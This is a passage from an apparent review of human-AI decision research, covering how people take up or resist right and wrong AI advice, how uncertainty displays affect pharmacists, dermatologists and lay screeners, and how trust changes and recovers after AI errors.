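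The weakness of the arrangement was that nothing prompted people to look again when they made the same mistake as the AI, which happened on about a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong. As a result, participants were wrong on about 38% of those pairs when they decided first, compared with 28% when they saw the AI's verdict from the start. A flag of doubt shown even when the user and the AI agreed might catch some of these shared mistakes, but the experiment did not include one.

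In two further experiments, Kokje and colleagues let participants ask for help. When participants could ask for the AI's verdict, they did so on 26.5% of face pairs and tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. When the verdict was already visible and they could ask for a score of how similar the faces were, they asked on 12.6% of pairs. When they did, they agreed with the AI less often, even when it was right. The researchers infer that people ask for a verdict when they are undecided and for a score when they already distrust the verdict.

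Neither option improved accuracy overall. Participants were less accurate on the pairs where they asked for a score, but they may have found those pairs hardest, so the score may not have been the cause.

### When AI advice replaces "I don't know"

People who think carefully sometimes conclude that they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The advice came from a language model that was almost always wrong about these details.

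Participants could choose whether to see the advice in the first four experiments, while in the fifth it appeared automatically. The last three experiments also included groups who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI | No money at stake: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
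|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The advice therefore replaced answers they would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In the experiment that measured confidence, AI advice raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

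Having money at stake made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but most still answered when they should have declined. In experiment 3, participants with AI and money at stake got 16% of questions right and declined 8%, which leaves 76% wrong. At 10 cents a question, they lost about 36 cents on average over six questions. Participants without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

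If people behave as they did in these experiments, doubt may be lost when one person passes a judgement to another. A nurse who isn't sure whether two drugs are safe together might say so to a doctor. If a chatbot gives her a fluent answer first, she may pass that answer on as fact, and the doctor will not know that she was unsure. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test advice that admitted doubt, so it is unknown whether a hedge would make people more willing to say "I don't know". A hedge may not be enough if having any answer to repeat is what stops them. Researchers could compare a hedged answer with a system that withholds its answer when it is unsure. Meanwhile, designers could let users record their own doubt next to their decision, so that the next person sees it.

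The results may not hold for a system that is usually right. With such a system, answering more often would often be an improvement. The researchers also counted tentative guesses, such as "green?", as answers, so their measure missed some of the doubt people expressed.

### When checking improves decisions

Checking can also do harm, because a user may talk herself out of good advice. Let *w* be the probability that the advice is wrong, *c* the share of wrong advice that she corrects by checking, and *m* the share of right advice that checking leads her to reject by mistake. Compared with simply following the advice, checking changes her accuracy by

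*w* × *c* − (1 − *w*) × *m*

A hypothetical expert corrects 60% of wrong advice and mistakenly rejects 5% of right advice. A hypothetical novice corrects 20% of wrong advice and mistakenly rejects 15% of right advice.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Checks everything; 5% of the advice is wrong | −1.75 points | −13.25 points |
| Checks only flagged cases; 30% of the flagged advice is wrong | +14.5 points | −4.5 points |

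The figures in the second row apply only to the flagged cases. The expert loses accuracy if she checks everything, because so much of the advice is correct that even a 5% rate of mistaken rejections outweighs the errors she corrects. She gains accuracy if she checks only the flagged cases, provided that the flagged advice really is more likely to be wrong. The novice loses accuracy either way.

This may explain why extra effort helped in some experiments and not in others. Experienced recruiters could often improve on a system that was wrong a quarter of the time, but not on a perfect one. Lay people who searched for answers to difficult medical questions often could not tell which answer the evidence supported. When the AI admits doubt, the useful response for a user in that position is to refer the case to someone who knows more and tell them the AI was unsure.

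## Which advice users accept and which they reject

More careful checking helps only if it changes what the user does with the advice. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires users to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Counting how often people follow an AI system measures neither. Researchers need to separately count how often users follow right and wrong advice and, where possible, record what users thought before they saw the advice.

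### Taking up right advice and resisting wrong advice

If a user and an AI system agree from the start, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the system. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the user's first answer differed from the advice and one of the two was right. This gives two rates:

take-up rate = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

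resistance rate = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Researchers call the take-up rate "relative AI reliance" and the resistance rate "relative self-reliance". Someone who always switches to the advice has a take-up rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and someone who never switches has the reverse. In both cases the rates add up to 100%, as they do on average for anyone who decides whether to switch by tossing a coin. A total above 100% means that the user switches to right advice more often than to wrong advice.

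In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) measured both rates in 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw a simulated AI's rating and could then change their own. The AI was wrong on five images. The researchers set each of its ratings at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, so it looked fairly sure every time, including when it was wrong.

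| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

The take-up rate was 10.0% (139 of 1,384), and the resistance rate was 85.6% (487 of 569). The dermatologists mostly kept their own answers, and their accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%. If they had adopted every AI verdict, they would have been right 79% of the time.

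The dermatologists gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 14.4% of cases, but gave up a wrong answer after right advice in only 10.0%, so the high resistance rate does not by itself show good judgement. The scoring explains some of this difference. Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as incorrect, so a dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion was scored as giving up a right answer, while one who moved from 20 to 55 was still scored as wrong. Measured by weight of advice, the dermatologists moved significantly further towards right advice than wrong advice, but the difference was tiny (d = 0.1).

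The choice of measure can greatly change the rate of over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes an older convention that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. By that convention, the dermatologists over-relied in 625 of 1,115 cases, or 56%. But in 543 of those 625 cases, they had answered wrongly before they saw the advice. The rate is 14.4% if we count only the right answers that they abandoned.

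### Why less reliance is not better reliance

Suppose a user decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI system that is right in 80 of them. She accepts 90% of the advice when it is right and the same share when it is wrong. She accepts right advice in 72 cases and rejects wrong advice in 2, so she decides 74 cases correctly.

Now suppose the designers hedge every recommendation and she accepts only 70% of them. Or suppose they hedge only 20 recommendations, 15 of which are wrong, and she accepts 40% of the hedged ones and 90% of the rest.

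| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Hedge on every case | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Hedge on 20 cases, 15 of them wrong | 69.5 | 9.5 | 79 |

Hedging every case reduces over-reliance, with the user accepting 14 wrong recommendations instead of 18, but it also leads the user to reject 24 right ones instead of 8. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would call the hedging a success. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that studies have often examined the two components of appropriate reliance separately.

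Even with well-placed hedges, she gets 79 cases right, one fewer than if she accepted all the advice, because she still rejects a tenth of the unhedged advice. If she accepted all the unhedged advice, she would get 86 right.

The example also assumes that hedges identify wrong advice more accurately than most systems could manage. If users have no other information, being more reluctant to accept a group of recommendations helps them only when more than half of those recommendations are wrong. A well-calibrated system would rarely produce such a group in a yes-or-no task, because it would recommend "no" whenever it put the chance of "yes" below 50%. The exception is a system that deliberately errs on one side, as many screening systems do.

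In a more realistic case, the AI might express doubt about 20 recommendations, 8 of which are wrong. If a screener responds by accepting 40% of them instead of 90%, without distinguishing right from wrong, she makes 9.6 correct decisions on average instead of 11.6. If she instead checks them, and then accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, she makes 15.2 correct decisions on average. The AI's doubt has to prompt her to use her own knowledge or other evidence, because being warier of all the advice makes her less accurate.

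Explanations can make users seem better at judging advice than they are. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant, and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ between right and wrong advice. As with the red-shaded words in the medical-question experiment, people may accept more advice without getting better at spotting errors, which still raises their score if most of the advice is right.

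### What the pharmacists decided

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when professionals see a system's uncertainty. It reports the decisions of the pharmacists whose eye movements Tsai and colleagues recorded. One group had only the match plot, and the other also had the histogram. The network identified the pills correctly in 79 of the 100 checks, but its recommendation was right in 82, because in three cases it misidentified a wrong drug and still correctly advised rejecting it.

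The table shows the share of correct decisions for each type of advice. Pharmacists without AI saw no advice, so their figures cover either all correctly filled bottles or all misfilled bottles.

| Drug in the bottle and AI advice | Checks per pharmacist | No AI | Match plot only | Match plot and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drug, AI says accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
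| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Correct drug, AI says reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against advice to approve the wrong drug. They base this on two checks per pharmacist, with 15 pharmacists in each group. The groups' rates of 83.3% and 76.7% therefore represent 25 and 23 of 30 decisions, a difference of two decisions.

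The evidence for the histogram's effect when the AI advised rejection comes from many more decisions. Pharmacists with the histogram followed more of the AI's correct advice to reject (about 317 of 330 cases, compared with 303 without it) and overruled more of its incorrect advice to reject (207 of 240, compared with 195). The second result contradicts Lester and colleagues' suggestion that the histogram made pharmacists more likely to reject a bottle whatever the AI advised, because pharmacists with the histogram rejected fewer of these bottles than those without it.

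General caution does fit the results when the AI correctly approved a bottle. Pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected 5.9% of these bottles, while those who didn't see it rejected 0.8%. Across 1,500 checks in each group, the histogram group approved about 16 fewer wrong drugs but rejected about 34 more correct ones. Lester and colleagues consider this worthwhile, since a needless rejection leads to a second check while a wrong drug can harm a patient. It may be less worthwhile in a real pharmacy. According to *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, recent pill-recognition models are more than 98% accurate, so nearly all the advice would be correct, and most of it would be to accept the bottle. Pharmacists handled this kind of advice worse with the histogram.

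When the AI wrongly advised rejection, both groups did worse than pharmacists without AI, who accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles. Pharmacists who saw a reference photograph beside the pills and the network's uncertainty on the screen still rejected about one in seven correctly filled bottles after this advice. The comparison is not exact because the checks without AI used different drugs, which may have been easier to identify.

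### Faster decisions and longer looks

Eye tracking showed that pharmacists with the histogram looked at the pills about 0.12 seconds longer than those without it, yet they decided faster. When the AI rightly advised rejection, they took 5.41 seconds on average, while those with the match plot alone took 6.33. When it wrongly advised rejection, the averages were 7.61 and 9.28 seconds. Pharmacists with the histogram were also faster when the AI advised acceptance.

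These results are compatible because looking at the pictures took up little of the total time. The median dwell times on the pills, the reference photograph and the AI displays add up to about two seconds, while decisions took five to nine. In the remaining time, the pharmacists may have been reading the prescription, moving the mouse or making up their minds. They could easily have spent 0.12 seconds longer looking at the pills and a second less hesitating. They looked at the histogram last in half of the checks, so perhaps they often used it to make their final decision.

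The difference in speed may also have come from the people in each group. The pharmacists with the histogram had an average age of 36, compared with 43 in the other group, and only one of them had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five. The average without AI combined both groups. If the younger pharmacists were quicker whatever the display, the histogram group would be faster than this average and the other group slower, which is largely what Lester and colleagues found. Their statistical model allowed for differences between individuals, but with 15 people in each group it is hard to separate the effect of the display from the effect of who used it. Comparing each pharmacist's speed with and without AI on the same bottles would test the display's effect more directly.

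Tsai and colleagues removed extreme dwell times and reported medians, whereas Lester and colleagues compared averages, which a few very slow decisions can raise.

### Distrusting advice and accepting it

The errors described so far could all have come from users who did not recognise wrong advice, but users may also accept advice they suspect is wrong. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both trust and acceptance in a pilot study of 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, of which 11 were deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on three seven-point questions about trust, transparency and their likelihood of acting on it, before learning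 whether it was right. They gained points for good decisions and lost them for bad ones.

After adjustment for other factors, participants rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than right ones. They nevertheless accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the right ones (112 of 680). In 50 cases, participants ran out of time to decide, and the researchers counted these as rejections. Without these cases, participants accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of the right ones.

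As Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge, the average ratings do not show that people knowingly accepted advice they distrusted. Suppose that everyone acted on their own rating, and that participants rated the advice they accepted 2.3 points higher than the advice they rejected. Since they accepted 83.5% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, their average ratings of right and wrong advice would differ by about 0.335 × 2.3 = 0.77 points. The observed gap could therefore appear even if nobody accepted advice they distrusted. To find out whether anyone did, researchers would need to report how participants rated the wrong advice they accepted.

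Although participants accepted half the wrong advice, they could to some extent tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Their judgement was far from reliable, but they made the right decision in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one. An exploratory analysis suggested that the difference in trust between right and wrong advice was larger among participants with more than ten years' experience and smaller in cases that participants found difficult.

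Choudhury and colleagues contrast their pilot's result with the dermatologists' strong reliance on their own judgement. Much of that contrast comes from how the studies measured reliance. The pilot did not record first answers, so we cannot tell people whom the advice misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. If we count only final answers, the dermatologists were wrong in 56% of the cases with wrong advice, slightly more than the 50% in the pilot. The tasks also differ. Nurses don't ordinarily make diagnoses on their own, and the researchers did not verify participants' credentials, so the pilot is a poor guide to how often physicians would accept such advice.

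Other studies confirm that trust and acceptance are only partly related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, how much people said they relied on the system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice (r = 0.425). Participants who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on the system less.

Among the dermatologists, those with more trust accepted correct advice more often but rejected wrong advice less often. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in acceptance of correct advice and 21% of the variance in rejection of wrong advice. Their test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%, so they probably mistook correlations for shares of variance. More experienced dermatologists accepted correct advice less often but rejected wrong advice more often. A display that only raises or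 lowers trust will probably not improve both acceptance of correct advice and rejection of wrong advice.

### Frequencies and first impressions in skin-cancer screening

In 2024, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* tested whether people use an AI's stated confidence better when it appears as a frequency. Fifty lay participants, most of them young and well educated, learned the warning signs of skin cancer and then judged 15 images, three of which showed melanoma. For each image, they gave an answer and their confidence, saw the AI's verdict and answered again. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 images. One group saw no measure of the AI's confidence, one saw the raw percentage and one saw a calibrated percentage. The last group saw frequencies, for example that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and be correct on 51 of those.

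Participants who saw frequencies switched to the AI's verdict more often when the AI was more confident (p < 0.001), while in the other three groups switching was unrelated to the AI's confidence. But seeing frequencies did not stop participants from switching to wrong advice.

| Display | Switched to wrong advice after a right first answer |
|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
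| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

These differences were not significant. Across all four groups, participants resisted wrong advice in 40 of 86 cases (47%) and accepted right advice in 154 of 289 (53%). They therefore switched to wrong advice at the same rate as to right advice, 53%. Their accuracy still rose from 53% to 67%, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

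Participants initially answered "cancer" for 59% of the images, although only a fifth showed cancer. They were less likely to change their answer after choosing "cancer" than after choosing "benign" (odds ratio 0.40), and less likely to change it when they had been confident. The advice reduced false alarms from 321 to 215 but left missed cancers almost unchanged, at 32 before and 34 after. Fear of missing a cancer may have made participants harder to reassure than to alarm. This caution would protect a patient when the AI wrongly calls a cancer benign, but it also leads participants to reject much of the AI's correct reassurance.

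### Which errors each signal can reveal

The three images that the AI got wrong explain why the frequencies could help participants follow its confidence without protecting them from its mistakes.

| Image the AI got wrong | AI's raw confidence | Participants right at first |
|---|---|---|
| A melanoma that the AI called benign | 94% | 43 of 50 |
| Second image | 82% | 37 of 50 |
| Third image | 64% | 6 of 50 |

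Of the 86 cases in which participants had the right answer and received wrong advice, 80 came from the two images on which the AI was confident. Calibration lowered the displayed confidence by only about eight points on average, so even a participant who understood the frequencies perfectly would have had little reason to doubt the advice on the melanoma. Showing doubt cannot help users when the AI is confident and wrong, and paying closer attention to the AI's confidence can make the error more persuasive.

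On these two images, participants' best protection against the wrong advice was their own judgement. Most of them already had the right answer, so the advice contradicted it. This gave them a chance to recognise the error, but they still gave up their right answers in more than half of the cases. They were novices who had just learned the warning signs, so they had little firm knowledge to set against the advice.

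The third image was the reverse case, in which the AI's confidence was relatively low but 44 participants made the same mistake as the AI and so saw no conflict with its advice. Only a sign of that low confidence could have prompted them to think again. When participants shared the AI's mistake, their own confidence rose by 13.3 points on a 100-point scale if they saw no measure of the AI's confidence, and fell by 2.5 points if they saw frequencies. Showing frequencies therefore removed the false reassurance participants got from agreeing with the AI.

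But removing it was not enough to correct the answer. Across the whole experiment, participants changed their answer in only 6 of the 375 cases where they had agreed with the AI. They had nothing else to consult and could answer only "benign" or "cancer", so they could not refer a doubtful image to someone else.

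## How trust changes with repeated use

The experience a user gains over a hundred cases with an AI system affects how she takes its next piece of advice. A radiologist may stop reading "low certainty" flags if many of the flagged scores turned out to be correct, or stop reading the scores after seeing the system miss an obvious cancer.

### Two things to learn from each outcome

Each time a user finds out whether advice was right, she can learn something about how often the system is right and something about whether its stated confidence means anything. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, combines the two. It is the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome:

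penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Wrong advice gets a penalty of about 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.36 at 60%, so admitting doubt cuts the penalty for an error by more than half. But it also raises the penalty for right advice, from almost nothing at 95% to 0.16 at 60%.

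A user who judged systems this way would forgive an error more readily if the system had expressed doubt than if it had expressed confidence. An error made with doubt might even increase her trust in the system's stated confidence. Suppose she thinks the stated confidence is either accurate or meaningless, and that if it is meaningless, the system is right 70% of the time whatever figure it displays. The last column of the table shows how each outcome should change her odds that the stated confidence is accurate.

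| Outcome | Probability if confidence is accurate | Probability if it is meaningless | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at 95% | 5% | 30% | Divided by 6 |
| Wrong at 60% | 40% | 30% | Multiplied by 1.33 |
| Right at 95% | 95% | 70% | Multiplied by 1.36 |
| Right at 60% | 60% | 70% | Multiplied by 0.86 |

If the system is wrong after stating 60% confidence, a user has one more mistake to count against it, but also slight evidence that it states lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. An error at 95% confidence counts against both its accuracy and its confidence ratings, and the user would need to see about six correct answers at 95% to restore her earlier odds that the ratings are reliable.

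### Doubt and visible error side by side

No experiment appears to have randomly assigned users to a system that admits doubt or one that is visibly unreliable and then followed their trust over repeated use. Of the two closest experiments, one compares these signals directly but only for single judgements, and the other follows users over time but leaves out the most important comparison.

The first is a puzzle experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*. Its 210 participants saw recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI system which puzzle piece to place. They took the instructor's point of view and judged whether the AI had picked the intended piece. The AI's placements were the same in every group, so its accuracy was too. One group saw only the AI's ordinary messages. Another could also see the AI's board, which made wrong pieces visible. A third could not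 see the board, but the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt whenever it was wrong.

Participants who had only the ordinary messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. Those who saw the descriptions and the expressed doubt accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones. They detected errors about as well as the participants who could see the board.

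In this task, well-placed doubt was about as useful as being able to see the error. But the researchers had used the known answers to decide where to place the doubt, so it was more accurate than any real system's would be. The precise descriptions also helped, so the doubt explains only part of the benefit. Participants still accepted more than a third of the wrong placements, although every one carried a warning. They could not know that the warnings were always right. Users who learned this over many cases might heed the warnings more, but the participants judged recordings and their answers had no consequences, so the experiment cannot show how trust would develop.

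### Five misleading answers in sixty

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) followed users over 60 rounds of a betting game. In each round, participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so participants had to rely on the stated confidence.

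In ordinary rounds, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only ordinary rounds. For two other groups, the AI's confidence was misleading in rounds 11 to 15. For one of these groups, the AI gave five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, and for the other, it gave five right answers with 10% to 40% confidence. Each group had about 30 participants.

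| Rounds 11 to 15 | Average earnings per round afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2 cents |
| Right, with low confidence | 4.2 cents |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 4.0 cents |

Participants who saw the confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the ordinary group. Hesitant right answers also lowered bets significantly. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that confident errors do more harm, but they tested each group only against the ordinary group. Both kinds of misleading answer reduced earnings by nearly the same amount. Confidence was also further off in the confident errors, by 85 percentage points on average, compared with 75 for the hesitant right answers. The average Brier penalties would be 0.73 for the confident errors and 0.57 for the hesitant right answers.

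The ordinary group may provide the best evidence that errors reduce trust less when the AI admits doubt. These participants each saw about 18 wrong answers, all given with fairly low confidence, yet their bets rose as the game went on. Five confident errors, by contrast, reduced bets. By the end, the ordinary group judged 89% of answers correctly, close to the roughly 91% that a perfect player would have managed, given that the two confidence ranges overlapped only between 45% and 55%.

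This supports the prediction from the Brier score, but high bets showed trust in the AI's stated confidence rather than in its answers, because a participant could also bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong. An AI that was often wrong would still have received high bets if it always reported low confidence when it was wrong. A radiologist might value such a system's flags of uncertainty but find its scores useless.

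The experiment also did not compare how users respond to the same wrong answers with and without an expression of doubt. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same answers and feedback, showing an accurate confidence figure to only one group, and recording how often each group later follows the advice.

### Following the confidence label

Without feedback, users have only the AI's confidence label to tell them how reliable its advice is. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of puzzles.

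The researchers called a confidence label calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence (seven). The AI had medium confidence on the other five. Its advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels.

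Fregosi and colleagues report participants' responses to the advice as odds. The table converts these odds into approximate percentages.

| AI's stated confidence | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 32% | 65% |
| Medium | 7% | 41% |
| Low | 12% | 14% |

Participants were more willing to change their answers when the AI's advice was labeled high confidence, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the label was low confidence, they ignored nearly all the advice, right or wrong, and corrected their own mistakes hardly more often than they abandoned right answers. They did better with medium-confidence advice, but the puzzles differed between labels, which may explain some of this.

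Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed when confidence and correctness did not match, because they rated the AI's advice as slightly more useful on calibrated puzzles (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale). This is possible, but someone who follows every high-confidence answer and ignores every low-confidence one will also gain on the calibrated puzzles and lose on the miscalibrated ones, without sensing anything. The confidence label also had a much larger effect on the usefulness ratings, which averaged 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low. Each participant saw both kinds of puzzle in one fixed sequence, so the experiment shows what happens when labels are right or wrong on particular cases. It doesn't compare a system people have learned to believe with one they have learned to doubt.

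Fregosi and colleagues also discuss contrary work from 2022, in which Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that making an AI appear more confident than it is can sometimes improve people's decisions. One possible reason appears in the low-confidence figures, where participants rejected most of the correct advice. A higher confidence label would have helped them on those puzzles, but it would also have made them more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

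A label that admits doubt may matter less once users see outcomes, since Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that observed accuracy affects trust more. Users may therefore give a system little credit for admitting doubt if they have often seen it be wrong.

### Algorithm aversion and errors on easy tasks

Some research suggests that people judge machines more harshly than their record justifies, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called algorithm aversion in 2015. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe the pattern as people abandoning fairly simple algorithmic tools after even minor mistakes and punishing them more than they would a human adviser.

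A user can rely less on a system after an error without being averse to it. Suppose a pharmacist, working alone, is right on 70% of difficult prescriptions and believes a system is right on 85%. If the system's errors lead her to lower that estimate to 80%, she has learned from them, and following the system is still her best choice when she has nothing else to go on. She shows aversion if she goes back to her own judgement and is right less often as a result.

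Anthis and colleagues tested how 577 American adults react to errors by a generative AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched it attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. The errors were on the simplest diagrams for half of the participants and on the most complex for the other half. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid what the chance is worth.

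| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool's record continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by 50 cents. Participants bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids differed by only 6 cents between one error and five, while the success rates would have justified a difference of 20 cents. Bids were low even after a single error. Algorithm aversion could explain the low bids, but so could participants' doubts about writing good instructions, since success also depended on those. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had neither a group that saw no errors nor one that hired a human to draw the diagrams.

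Participants bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.161). The researchers had expected easy errors to do more harm because they are more surprising and leave users less certain how well the tool will perform. They cite two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed on an easy task. Easy errors did slightly but significantly lower participants' ratings of how well AI performs, so attitudes changed more clearly than behaviour, as with trust and reliance elsewhere.

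Anthis and colleagues propose that people may accept an odd pattern of errors as long as they can see the pattern. Nobody is confused, for example, that a calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but useless at conversation. If they are right, a mammography system that regularly marks harmless calcifications might keep its users' trust better than one that makes fewer but unpredictable errors. The experiment did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn, so it did not test this idea.

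### Early and late errors

The timing of an error can also affect trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine they were military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. Most saw it raise one false alarm, either minor or severe, which came first, last or somewhere in between. A control group saw no errors. Afterwards, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

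Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a minor error on that image. Severe late errors significantly lowered trust only in the military scenario, by about 0.85 points compared with no error. One participant who saw a severe mistake wrote that it was only one, "but it was a really big one". Some who saw an early mistake said they got over a bad first impression once the AI got the other images right.

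Freel and colleagues attribute the timing effect to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight, but their design cannot distinguish this from ordinary learning. Participants who saw the error first then saw 13 correct classifications before rating their trust, while those who saw it last rated their trust immediately afterwards. If the researchers had shown everyone another 13 correctly classified images before asking, the late error might have lowered trust no more than the early one.

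The results are also less firm than the headline finding suggests. Each of the 16 groups had about 23 people, and when the researchers left out those who saw no error, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They have a stronger case when they warn that a company could make a product look more trustworthy by arranging a demonstration to end well. A hospital could guard against this by choosing the order of the test cases itself.

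### Does trust recover?

In the betting game, participants had 45 ordinary rounds to regain their trust in the AI after it made five confident errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues also ran versions with one to nine such errors. The table shows how participants behaved after round 40.

| Confident errors seen | Average bet after round 40 | Judged the AI's answer correctly after round 40 |
|---|---|---|
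| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

A single confident error had no significant effect on bets, but three or more did. People who had seen five errors were again interpreting the AI's confidence almost as well as people who had seen none, but they still bet 1.5 cents less.

This slow recovery can be rational. In the example at the start of this section, each confident error cuts the odds that the AI's stated confidence is accurate to a sixth, while each confident right answer raises them by only 36%. After five errors, a perfectly logical user would need about 30 right answers, each given at 95% confidence, to regain her original level of trust. She would also have reason to wonder whether the errors came from a fault that might return.

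Users also trusted the AI less on tasks where it had not made confident errors. In another version, the AI answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made confident errors on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Distrusting the AI on both types makes sense if they could share a fault, as they might when one model answers both. The same reaction would be harmful in a hospital where the mammography and chest X-ray software came from different companies but radiologists thought of both as "the AI".

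Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found that users' behaviour recovered completely after a period of bad advice. Their 131 participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, or distinguished photographs from AI-generated images, first alone and later with mock AI advice. The advice was about 90% correct at first, then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% before it improved again. The researchers measured performance with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a person separates the two categories better. Participants averaged 0.95 alone. With advice, they scored about 2.0 before the bad phase, between 1.3 and 1.4 during it and 2.0 after it.

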